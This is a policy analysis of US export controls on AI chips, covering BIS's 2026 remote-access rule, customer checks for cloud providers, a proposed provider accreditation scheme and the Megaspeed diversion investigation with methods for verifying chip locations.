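BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for chips shipped to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. The treatment of remote access therefore still differs from that of physical shipments, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "further aligning" the two.

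There is a reasonable case for the difference, because a provider can cut off a tenant that breaks the rules, while nobody can easily recover chips from a company that owns them. But cutting off a tenant does not take back a model that the tenant has already trained and copied.

Providers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. BIS's normal timetable for an application is also 90 days, not counting time spent on questions and checks. A provider that applied on the day the rule came out could therefore still be waiting at the deadline. This is even more likely for a provider that first spent a month tracing its customers' owners.

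A provider could instead end the service or reduce it to 12 million TPP. Either might breach the customer's contract, depending on whether it allows for changes in export law. A separate 30-day clause protects some shipments already on their way, but not services.

A provider that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters to a company still building data centres, but it is weaker against one that already has all the chips it needs, especially if a long Chinese contract pays for them.

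### Recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from the licence requirement in section 744.24. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS argues that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exemption does not appear to depend on the customer's size or record, so a Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 H100s in Germany for a recommender system, and its provider's supplier would not need a licence.

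Exempting a use lets Chinese internet companies continue a large and fairly ordinary part of their business abroad, and spares BIS from processing licences for it. But the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. If the customer switches to a use that isn't exempt, the provider has to obtain a licence for it.

Providers often cannot see what their customers are running, especially when renting out whole servers. Power use and network traffic give some clues, because a long training run keeps chips busy and exchanging data in a regular pattern. But training a large recommender system produces some of the same signs. A provider may have to rely on the customer's written description, but Morgan Lewis has warned that this is not enough when other evidence contradicts it.

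A company that rents chips for both general-purpose use and its recommendation software would be safest with two separate clusters under separate contracts. The provider could then count the general-purpose cluster against the 12 million limit and restrict the other to the recommendation software. The customer would lose some flexibility, but an inspector would have something definite to check.

### American companies in the five countries

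BIS added Malaysia and the other four countries because it considers the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal". The licence requirement applies even when a buyer has no Chinese customers. A supplier now needs a licence to provide a Malaysian hospital with even a single server containing controlled chips, unless an exception applies. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

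BIS requires monthly reports in return for exempting American-headquartered companies, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, so when an American cloud company buys from an outside supplier, the supplier reports. Monthly reports would give BIS newer information than the half-yearly reports under the October 2024 accreditation scheme. A supplier can report what it delivered and where, but usually not who rented the chips afterwards.

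The exemption removes only the licence requirement based on the country. If an American company in Malaysia rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer, section 744.24 applies to it as it would to a local competitor. The exemption is therefore less of a security risk than it first appears, because section 744.24 still covers the main concern about remote access.

The rule still uses nationality as a substitute for vetting. US authorities have good reason to treat an American parent differently from a company they cannot reach, because they can investigate it, obtain its records and prosecute its managers. These powers give them reason to expect honest answers, but do not show that a particular site has locks, logs or competent staff.

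The wording may exempt more companies than BIS intended, because it covers any buyer that is headquartered in the United States "or" has an ultimate parent there. The same wording broadens the control on Chinese companies by catching a subsidiary in one country with a parent in another, but in an exemption it narrows the licence requirement. Read literally, the exemption would cover a US-headquartered subsidiary of a Malaysian group, so some foreign operators could gain by running their international business from an American office. A subsidiary of a Chinese group would still need a licence under the older headquarters test.

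The rule expands the use of individual approval in chip manufacturing. Under an earlier rule, factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. They can show otherwise in several ways, but BIS has now left fewer of these available for chips from designers that lack "approved" or "authorized" status and are based, or have a parent based, in certain countries. These designers therefore have more reason to seek that status.

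Under the October 2024 scheme, BIS expected host governments to give assurances before an operator could gain accreditation. It now warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Singapore and Thailand could avoid those penalties by policing their data centres, but this would not make it easier for their own companies to get chips. Offering to exempt well-supervised operators would give both governments and operators a stronger reason to cooperate.

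### Authorship and the dispute over past services

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. That is odd for a technical regulation that BIS has to administer. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in Stan's report, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The two offices' involvement may give the rule more political weight, but BIS's licensing officers will have to interpret terms that others wrote.

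*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of diversion allegations. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had called the measure long-awaited, and the House had voted on its own solution ten months earlier. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles diversion to China.

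The sharpest legal disagreement is over services that began before the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave remote access to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If some of those services were unlawful, providers could face penalties for past years, and their suppliers might too.

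Providers can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Wiley Rein states that before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. BIS also made a new rule to cover these services, which it would have had little need to do if the old rules already covered them.

The government's case would be stronger where a Chinese company picked the hardware, paid for it in advance and had sole use of it for its whole working life. The 2009 opinion fits that arrangement less well than it fits a provider that owns its servers and sells capacity to many customers. An official could argue that the Chinese company was the real end user of the chips, so the supplier had needed a licence under the headquarters test since November 2023. Services for military intelligence or weapons programmes were also risky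 well before this rule, as BIS had warned in May 2025.

This uncertainty could discourage the applications that BIS wants. To continue an existing service, a provider has to disclose that it has been supplying a Chinese company with large amounts of computing power. A provider that fears an investigation into that earlier service may quietly drop the customer instead of applying. BIS could reduce that fear by promising not to penalise services that complied with its published opinions, while keeping the right to pursue smuggling and false statements.

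As with the October 2024 scheme, BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. It is accepting them until 19 January 2027 and can then change the threshold or the method of adding up sites. The deadline for existing services falls 29 days after comments close, so providers will probably have to apply, or give up their Chinese customers, before they know whether BIS will change either.

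## Accrediting cloud providers for the customers they serve

Under the November 2026 rule, cloud providers need to know which of their customers are headquartered in China, but checking carefully does not make it easier for them to get chips. Since 2023, researchers and the US Commerce Department have proposed requiring providers to identify and monitor customers. These proposals contain most of the parts that an accreditation scheme for controlled chips would need, but none is a full scheme.

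### Customer checks borrowed from banking

Banks have to identify their customers, find out who owns them and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. The full checks would apply only to customers using about as many operations as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Only a handful of developers would have crossed that threshold in 2023, and the government would revise it as training methods improved.

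The provider would collect such a customer's registration documents and the names of its directors. It would identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. It would check these details against official registries, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and investigate anyone the customer sublet it to. The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding or large flows of data to or from a country of concern.

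A customer's total use builds up over time, so Egan and Heim suggest alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because anyone who needs thousands of chips usually has to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because they thought it would lose American companies business and push China towards its own suppliers. They wanted BIS to require a licence for providing above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List, and to use what providers learned to decide whether to add restrictions. The November 2026 rule is much broader. It covers any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau and rents more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

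The history of bank regulation is only partly encouraging. As Egan and Heim recount, US regulators did not enforce the main reporting law between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also learned to split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. By 2022, complying with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year.

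### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can enforce only the rules it can detect customers breaking. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several others to find out what data providers already collect. They conclude that providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify some of what customers do, and enforce rules by limiting access. How well a provider could verify customers' activities varies greatly with what it has to check.

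| Question | What the provider has | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Names, identity documents, payment details, internet addresses | The customer can falsify much of this or hide behind a shell company |
| How much computing power is it using? | Number and type of chips, and hours of use, from billing records | Hard to falsify, but covers only this provider |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Power use, network traffic, sometimes the activity of each chip | The customer can disguise the pattern, usually at a cost in efficiency |
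| What is the work for? | The customer's own statement | The provider normally cannot read the code or data |
| Who uses resold capacity? | The reseller's identity and total use | The reseller has to supply its customers' names |
| What does the customer rent elsewhere? | Nothing | Other providers hold the records |

Chip-hours are the most reliable evidence because providers already need them for billing. Telling training from other work is possible but less certain. Researchers have built software that distinguished AI workloads across ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. But such tests have mostly used workloads the researchers ran themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial cloud. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means a report to a regulator.

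The purpose of the work is much harder to establish. Power use and network traffic cannot show whether a language model will answer shoppers' questions or analyse intelligence reports. Confidential computing might eventually help by using secure areas of a chip to let customers prove selected facts about their work, such as which data they used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. Confidential computing can also stop the provider from seeing a customer's data at all, so its effect depends on whether the rules require customers to prove anything.

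### Commerce's customer-identification proposal

The US government came close to requiring customer checks in 2024. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules making American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify foreign customers' identities. The order was aimed at hackers who rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers that train large models. Commerce combined both requirements in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

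AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a page in an online collection of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the terms. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to obtain and verify a foreign customer's name, address and beneficial owners, using the same 25% threshold as Egan and Heim. It would also have had to record how the customer paid and the IP addresses it logged in from. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its procedures to Commerce every year. Commerce could have requested an audit.

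A provider would also have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights.

Foreign resellers would have had to run the same identity checks. The American provider would have had to produce a reseller's written procedures within ten days if Commerce asked for them, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem. This would have made the provider responsible for companies that Commerce could not easily reach.

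One part of the proposal resembled accreditation. Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme to detect and stop abuse of its services. Commerce would consider how well the provider supervised resellers, whether it cooperated with investigators, and whether it joined an industry group that shared data about abuse. The provider would have to report changes every year, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

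This bargain would not work for chip exports without changes. A good abuse programme might catch a hacker whose name the provider never learned, but chip controls depend on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. An accreditation scheme for controlled chips would therefore have to keep the identity checks and offer relief from licence requirements instead.

The proposal would have applied to every foreign customer's IaaS account, including free trials and small virtual servers. But it would not have covered American providers' foreign subsidiaries, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). A provider in Texas that rented chips to a Chinese developer would have had to identify the developer, but the provider's Malaysian subsidiary would not. The November 2026 rule has the opposite gap, covering foreign subsidiaries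 but not providers in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments until 29 April 2024. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little evidence of the threat or of how the checks would reduce it. Commenters on an earlier notice had warned that skilled hackers would get past identity checks. That objection is serious for a rule meant to catch somebody who needs one cheap server for a day, but weaker for checks on a company renting hundreds of AI chips for months, which has to sign a large contract and pay for it.

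Commerce never finalised the rule, and AGORA still lists it as proposed. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required the reports on model training. The identity checks were based on Trump's 2021 order, so the revocation left that basis in place.

### Proposals since 2025

BIS has not replaced the provider accreditation in the AI Diffusion Rule. It withdrew its draft replacement from White House review on 13 March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that a draft withdrawn the same day, apparently the same one, would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. An official told Bloomberg that discussions of the draft had been preliminary.

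Congress has enacted neither trusted status for American companies' foreign data centres nor the Remote Access Security Act.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes customer checks in a plan for halting dangerous training runs worldwide, alongside a chip registry and limits built into the hardware. The plan would restrict developers in every country, so it would need far wider international agreement than an American export control.

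In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) focus on measures that BIS could introduce within about a year. They propose that BIS accredit independent auditors to confirm that exporters had checked their customers properly. Cloud providers would also calculate how much computing power each large customer had used and report it twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate both measures as moderately effective, because a sophisticated customer could still evade them. BIS had no system for accrediting such auditors when the paper was written.

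### One customer at three providers

Suppose a Shanghai developer rents 10 million TPP from each of three unconnected providers, in Japan, Germany and Australia. None of the providers knows about the other contracts.

| Provider | TPP rented | Approximate H100s | Share of the 12 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10,000,000 | 630 | 83% |
| Germany | 10,000,000 | 630 | 83% |
| Australia | 10,000,000 | 630 | 83% |
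| Customer's total | 30,000,000 | 1,900 | 250% |

The November rule counts unlinked sites separately, so none of the three contracts triggers it. The customer still has two and a half times the amount that would require a licence at a single site.

The customer would struggle to train one model across all three sites, but it could use each site for a different part of the work. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing power as the final training run. The customer could run its experiments in Japan, train the final model in Germany and answer users' questions from Australia.

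A limit on total operations would miss this too if each provider counted alone. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for calculating a customer's use:

Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

In six months, 630 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The customer's total across the three sites is about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling for training. If that limit applied per customer, this customer would exceed it, while each provider would see only about 40% of the limit.

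Heim and colleagues are less worried about splitting. They argue that each new generation of leading models needs about ten times the computing power of the last, so a developer staying under a threshold set just above existing models would need more than ten very large providers. This argument does not apply to a limit of 760 H100s, because far more companies can supply 630 chips than can supply tens of thousands.

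Somebody therefore has to add up the developer's contracts across providers. Providers could compare customer lists, but competitors that exchange such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this, and suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets companies find the names their lists share without revealing the others. Reporting to BIS would be simpler, since BIS could add up the contracts itself. Providers would need to report each customer's ultimate parent, because the developer could sign each contract through a different subsidiary.

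The reporting threshold has to be well below the legal limit. If providers reported at 80% of 12 million TPP, all three contracts would appear in BIS's records. At 50%, the customer would need at least six providers to keep its 30 million TPP unreported. It could still do that, but only by dividing its work into smaller pieces and negotiating more contracts.

### A provider authorisation, step by step

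The design below combines these proposals with earlier accreditation schemes. No government or author has proposed it as a whole, and the customer thresholds below 12 million TPP are illustrative. An approved provider could buy controlled chips without individual licences and serve most customers without consulting BIS. In return, it would accept duties covering its own conduct and its customers'.

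1. Any provider headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries could apply, as with National status in the AI Diffusion Rule. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both would need approval. Applicants would also disclose financial ties to AI developers, because Heim and colleagues warn that a provider may help a developer it owns or depends on to hide violations.

2. The provider would meet a published security standard, confirmed every year by an outside assessor, as BIS required in January 2025. Heim and colleagues consider good commercial security adequate against most opportunistic attackers but not against state-backed hackers. The strictest requirements should therefore apply to sites that host the most valuable models.

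3. Checks would increase with the size of the customer, following Egan and Heim's suggestion of light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest users. Below 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s, the provider would verify the customer's name and payment details and screen it automatically against US lists. Above that, it would investigate ownership and ask for a description of the work. A company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country would need BIS's approval before its total at all approved providers passed 12 million TPP.

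4. Ownership checks would cover control as well as shareholdings. Five Chinese investors with 20% each would own a whole company without any of them reaching the 25% line in the 2023 and 2024 proposals. The provider would also have to establish where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a list of individual owners may not reveal. Avellar and Grunewald recommend commercial databases that trace corporate links, but warn that incomplete data can miss a well-hidden owner.

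5. Resellers would carry out the same checks and give the provider their customers' names. The provider would count resold chips towards the final customer's total. The ten-day and 30-day deadlines in Commerce's 2024 proposal could apply here.

6. The provider would tell BIS about any customer that reached 6 million TPP, half the legal limit, within the 15 days that Commerce proposed for training reports. For a company from Macau or a D:5 country, the report would have to come before the customer got access. BIS would combine reports under each ultimate parent and warn the providers when a restricted customer's total approached 12 million.

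7. Every large contract would let the provider reduce or stop the service. Egan and Heim want the government to be able to order a pause, and Heim and colleagues add milder measures, such as stopping a single workload, along with a process for appeals. The provider would suspend a customer that refused to identify its owners or exceeded the limit without approval. BIS would have to decide appeals quickly, since a mistaken suspension could shut down a legitimate business.

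8. An auditor accredited by BIS would examine the provider's records twice a year, combining Avellar and Grunewald's two audit proposals. It would compare the chips delivered with the hours billed. A provider with 5,000 H100s has about 21.9 million chip-hours to sell in six months. If its bills covered only 15 million, the auditor would ask for power records to show that the rest of the chips had been idle. The missing 6.9 million chip-hours would be enough to train DeepSeek's V3 model twice.

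9. Smaller breaches would lead to fines, and serious or repeated ones to loss of status. A provider that lost its status would need individual licences for new chips and for continuing to serve restricted customers above the limit. BIS could remove a provider quickly for misconduct, but for a change of policy it would have to give longer notice than Samsung and SK Hynix got.

BIS could impose most of these duties on foreign providers without a new law. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS can already attach cloud restrictions to licences for chip exports, and the 2024 data-centre scheme attached similar conditions to an authorisation. Data centres in the United States are harder to cover. Commerce could return to the emergency powers behind its 2024 proposal, but Heim and colleagues note that critics could see a permanent state of "national emergency" as government overreach. The Remote Access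 Security Act would be a clearer legal basis.

### Cutting off access

The best argument for accrediting providers is that they keep control of the chips. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can switch off a rented server at any time and already knows how much each customer has used. A government can therefore allow a customer some access and withdraw it later, which it cannot do with exported chips.

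A provider's ability to suspend access is most useful against a customer that is running a model. A chatbot company that depends on 1,000 rented H100s loses that capacity as soon as the provider suspends it, and has to find other chips to keep serving its users. Suspension is less useful against a customer that is training a model, because the customer can copy the finished model and leave. Logs could later show who trained it and which provider failed to ask questions, but the customer would still have the model.

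Timing therefore matters, because a customer with 630 H100s could match the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about six months. A twice-yearly audit might reveal the work only as it finished. A report made before the customer got access would leave the full six months to act, though larger contracts would leave less time. For restricted customers, requiring approval before access does more to prevent harm than being able to disconnect them later.

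The control also works only if the provider uses it. Suspending a customer that rents hundreds of chips costs the provider revenue, and a small provider may depend on one or two such contracts. The threat of losing accreditation outweighs the lost revenue only if the provider still wants new chips.

### Privacy, small providers and foreign customers

A provider can count chip-hours without reading anybody's code or data. Heim and colleagues note that European data-protection law mainly protects individuals, whereas almost all customers of this size are companies. These points answer only part of the privacy objection, because ownership checks still involve personal data. Egan and Heim's list includes owners' dates of birth, home addresses and identity numbers. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States.

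The authorisation could avoid most of this conflict by leaving personal documents with the provider. BIS needs the customer's name, ultimate parent and total TPP, and could ask for more in an investigation. Some companies would still worry about confidentiality. Heim and colleagues mention US intelligence orders that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022, which helps explain why a foreign customer might distrust any new reporting to the US government.

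Cost was a stronger objection to Commerce's 2024 proposal than it is to this design. The i2Coalition (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024) represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, most of them small or medium-sized. The proposal would have required a web host to verify a foreign customer who wanted a free trial. Under this design, a threshold of 63 H100s spares such companies the ownership checks, and a company with no controlled chips would not need to join the scheme.

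Accreditation would still be a burden for small AI cloud companies, because a provider with 1,000 H100s has to pay for security assessments and audits out of much less revenue than Microsoft has. Heim and colleagues warn that such costs could strengthen the largest providers. Exempting small providers would be risky, though, because a customer that wanted to split its work would go to them first. Commerce's proposal included a consortium that would give smaller providers tools and expertise, and accredited auditors could use a standard, cheaper review for companies with few large customers. A provider that still found accreditation too expensive could keep using individual licences.

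Foreign governments may object to their providers reporting on local customers to the United States. The thresholds limit how often this would happen, but a large Malaysian bank using a Malaysian provider could still cross them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the allied government in the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with the United States. This would respect local law and might persuade more countries to take part. But the scheme would then depend on governments that want data-centre investment and may be slow to report problems. The agreement would therefore need deadlines for sharing reports on restricted customers, and BIS could suspend new approvals in a country that missed them.

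Commenters told Commerce that foreign customers could move to suppliers outside the United States, and ITIF feared that the rules would create an appearance of inappropriate government interference. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many customers would leave. The risk was real under the 2024 proposal because it covered only American providers, so a German company that disliked the questions could have moved to a European provider using the same Nvidia chips.

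Customers would find it harder to avoid duties attached to the chips. The European provider would need to meet similar terms to get approved status, so the customer would gain less by moving. A customer who wanted to avoid American rules altogether would need a provider with enough chips from another country, such as Huawei's. Heim and colleagues describe a "club approach" that would give countries advanced chips only if they adopted common oversight standards. They warn that it could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in chips. The same is true of provider accreditation, because its main reward is access to those chips.

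## The Megaspeed case and how commitments are checked

Under a provider authorisation, BIS would depend heavily on what cloud companies reported about their chips and customers. The best-known intermediary that US officials came to suspect is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By December 2026 the United States had blacklisted it over the risk of diversion, but nobody had publicly proved that it sent any chips to China.

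### Owners, customers and quantities

AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) describes the company's business filings. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. The same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million.

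Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, led Megaspeed when it entered the chip business. Nvidia endorsed the company within four days of its creation in 2023, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today. This was a supplier's commercial endorsement, and four days leaves little time for vetting. By comparison, BIS's committee allowed itself 30 days to decide on a Validated End User after receiving a complete application.

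Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. US rules then generally allowed such rentals outside China, so renting to Alibaba was not in itself a violation. One of Megaspeed's suppliers was Aivres, an American company tied to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* explains that Aivres could lawfully buy Nvidia products and resell them if it followed US export rules.

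Reports of how much Megaspeed bought vary widely. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* gave an early figure for its planned purchases. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* later cited figures from customs data. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) drew its figures from internal documents that Reuters reviewed. Its title gives the total in Singapore dollars.

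| Amount (US dollars) | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Nvidia products that Megaspeed was about to buy over the year from June 2024 | Newspaper investigation |
| $3 billion | All of Megaspeed's assets in 2024 | Company filings |
| $4.6 billion | 136,000 chips imported between 2023 and November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware | Megaspeed's internal records |

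The last figure covers 110 contracts approved in 2024 and 2025, according to The News International's *Megaspeed's $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026). The difference between the contracts and the imports does not reliably measure missing chips, because some contracts may never have led to a delivery and the records may count the same servers both when Megaspeed bought them and when it passed them on. The more troubling claim is that Megaspeed imported far more chips than it had running at its sites.

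The contracts include transactions with an Alibaba subsidiary. If Megaspeed kept the chips and rented them out, the deals were probably lawful at the time. If it sold or handed over the chips, it would have needed a licence under the headquarters test, even if it delivered them in Malaysia.

### Investigations and the blacklisting

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). BIS inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre late that year, and the visit raised further suspicion, Tom's Hardware reports. Americans found Nvidia products that Megaspeed had ordered still in their boxes at a Malaysian technology park, according to The New York Times. Unopened products may mean that a building is behind schedule or that someone plans to send them elsewhere.

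In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check the same month and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The joint statement does not give the results of the check.

US officials alleged that Megaspeed's sites either gave Chinese companies remote access to chips or re-exported them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the Times investigation. These are very different accusations, because remote access was generally legal at the time. Nvidia repeatedly said it had found no evidence of diversion or smuggling. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and in November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer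 Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred. One of the other six companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will pursue all legal avenues.

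*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that the US and Singapore investigations were both still open the next day. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Singapore's police are investigating suspected breaches of Singapore law, not of US export rules.

The End-User Review Committee made the listing decision and also decides who becomes a Validated End User. It could have refused Megaspeed accreditation because of the risk, without proving a crime. But Megaspeed had little reason to apply, because a data centre in Malaysia could generally buy controlled chips without a licence until November 2026.

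### Checking who is behind the company

Screening Megaspeed's name against US government lists would have found nothing before the blacklisting. Avellar and Grunewald propose an enhanced customer check, in which an exporter would collect the names of a buyer's owners, directors and top executives, the addresses of its sites and its intended use of the chips. Software would then search corporate records for links to restricted companies. BIS could compare the results with shipment records to find large customers whom nobody had checked.

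For Megaspeed, this check would have led first to its parent company, Swiftdata, which was set up seven months after Megaspeed took its new name, and then to the question of who owned Swiftdata. An examiner who read only the list of officers might still have missed Huang, whom investigators later interviewed as the company's head. Media reports cited by AsiaOne say that she stopped being managing director in November 2023, but the Justice Department describes her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August.

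Ownership checks are fairly cheap because they use documents and commercial databases, and an exporter can do them before anything ships. However, they can miss somebody who runs a company without appearing in its records. Interviews and checks of bank signatories and the names on major contracts would help to identify such people, but would cost more.

The next check compares a customer's declared use of the chips with its actual business. Avellar and Grunewald give this method their lowest effectiveness rating because a front company can choose a line of business that justifies its orders. A cloud company is an especially good cover because it can always say it expects more customers.

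An examiner would have found better questions to ask in Megaspeed's accounts than in its description of itself. The company reported spending only about $845,000 in cash on investments in 2024, while its assets grew by nearly $3 billion. Suppliers may have given it credit, or customers may have paid in advance. Neither would be improper, but an examiner would want to know who had financed the growth, because a Chinese customer that had paid for most of the hardware might have been its real end user.

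### Counting chips on site

An inspector at a data centre can compare the serial numbers on its chips with a list of what should be there, but BIS has no such list for most operators. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and export records show cumulative shipments, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require operators to log their stock. US export filings also omit servers that Taiwanese companies ship directly to Malaysia.

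Checking every chip would be slow. Megaspeed's reported 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, and at five minutes per server an inspector would need about 35 working weeks. A random sample is much quicker. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs to sample about 300 chips for a 95% chance. The inspector has to choose the serial numbers, because an operator would choose chips it still had.

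A physical count can also fail if the hardware is fake. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged use of non-working replicas with real-looking labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore confirm who is showing them around and switch on some of the servers. They can also identify a working chip by a cryptographic key stored in its hardware, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

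The *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shows that the agency can make few visits. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after. These checks covered every kind of item that BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. By comparison, BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025. Export control officers posted to US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. BIS does not give the number of officers alongside these figures.

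BIS has been hiring more enforcement staff, and the administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt this would be enough and suggest using accredited private auditors for some inspections. They would reserve physical visits for high-risk exports and use live video for the rest. In a video inspection, the auditor tells staff which racks to open and gives them a code to hold up to the camera. Video costs less than a visit, but a company could try to replace the feed with AI-generated video.

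Alternatively, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An operator would struggle to retrieve a chip from Shanghai in that time. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so data centres already have routines for removing chips. The scheme would need a central register of chips, secure storage at embassies and people who could recognise counterfeits. It would be more awkward for newer systems in which several processors share a board.

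### Checking location from a distance

BIS could also check location without a visit by using the response-time test it suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip in Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These costs are small compared with the value of the chips. Engineers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for the Blackwell family.

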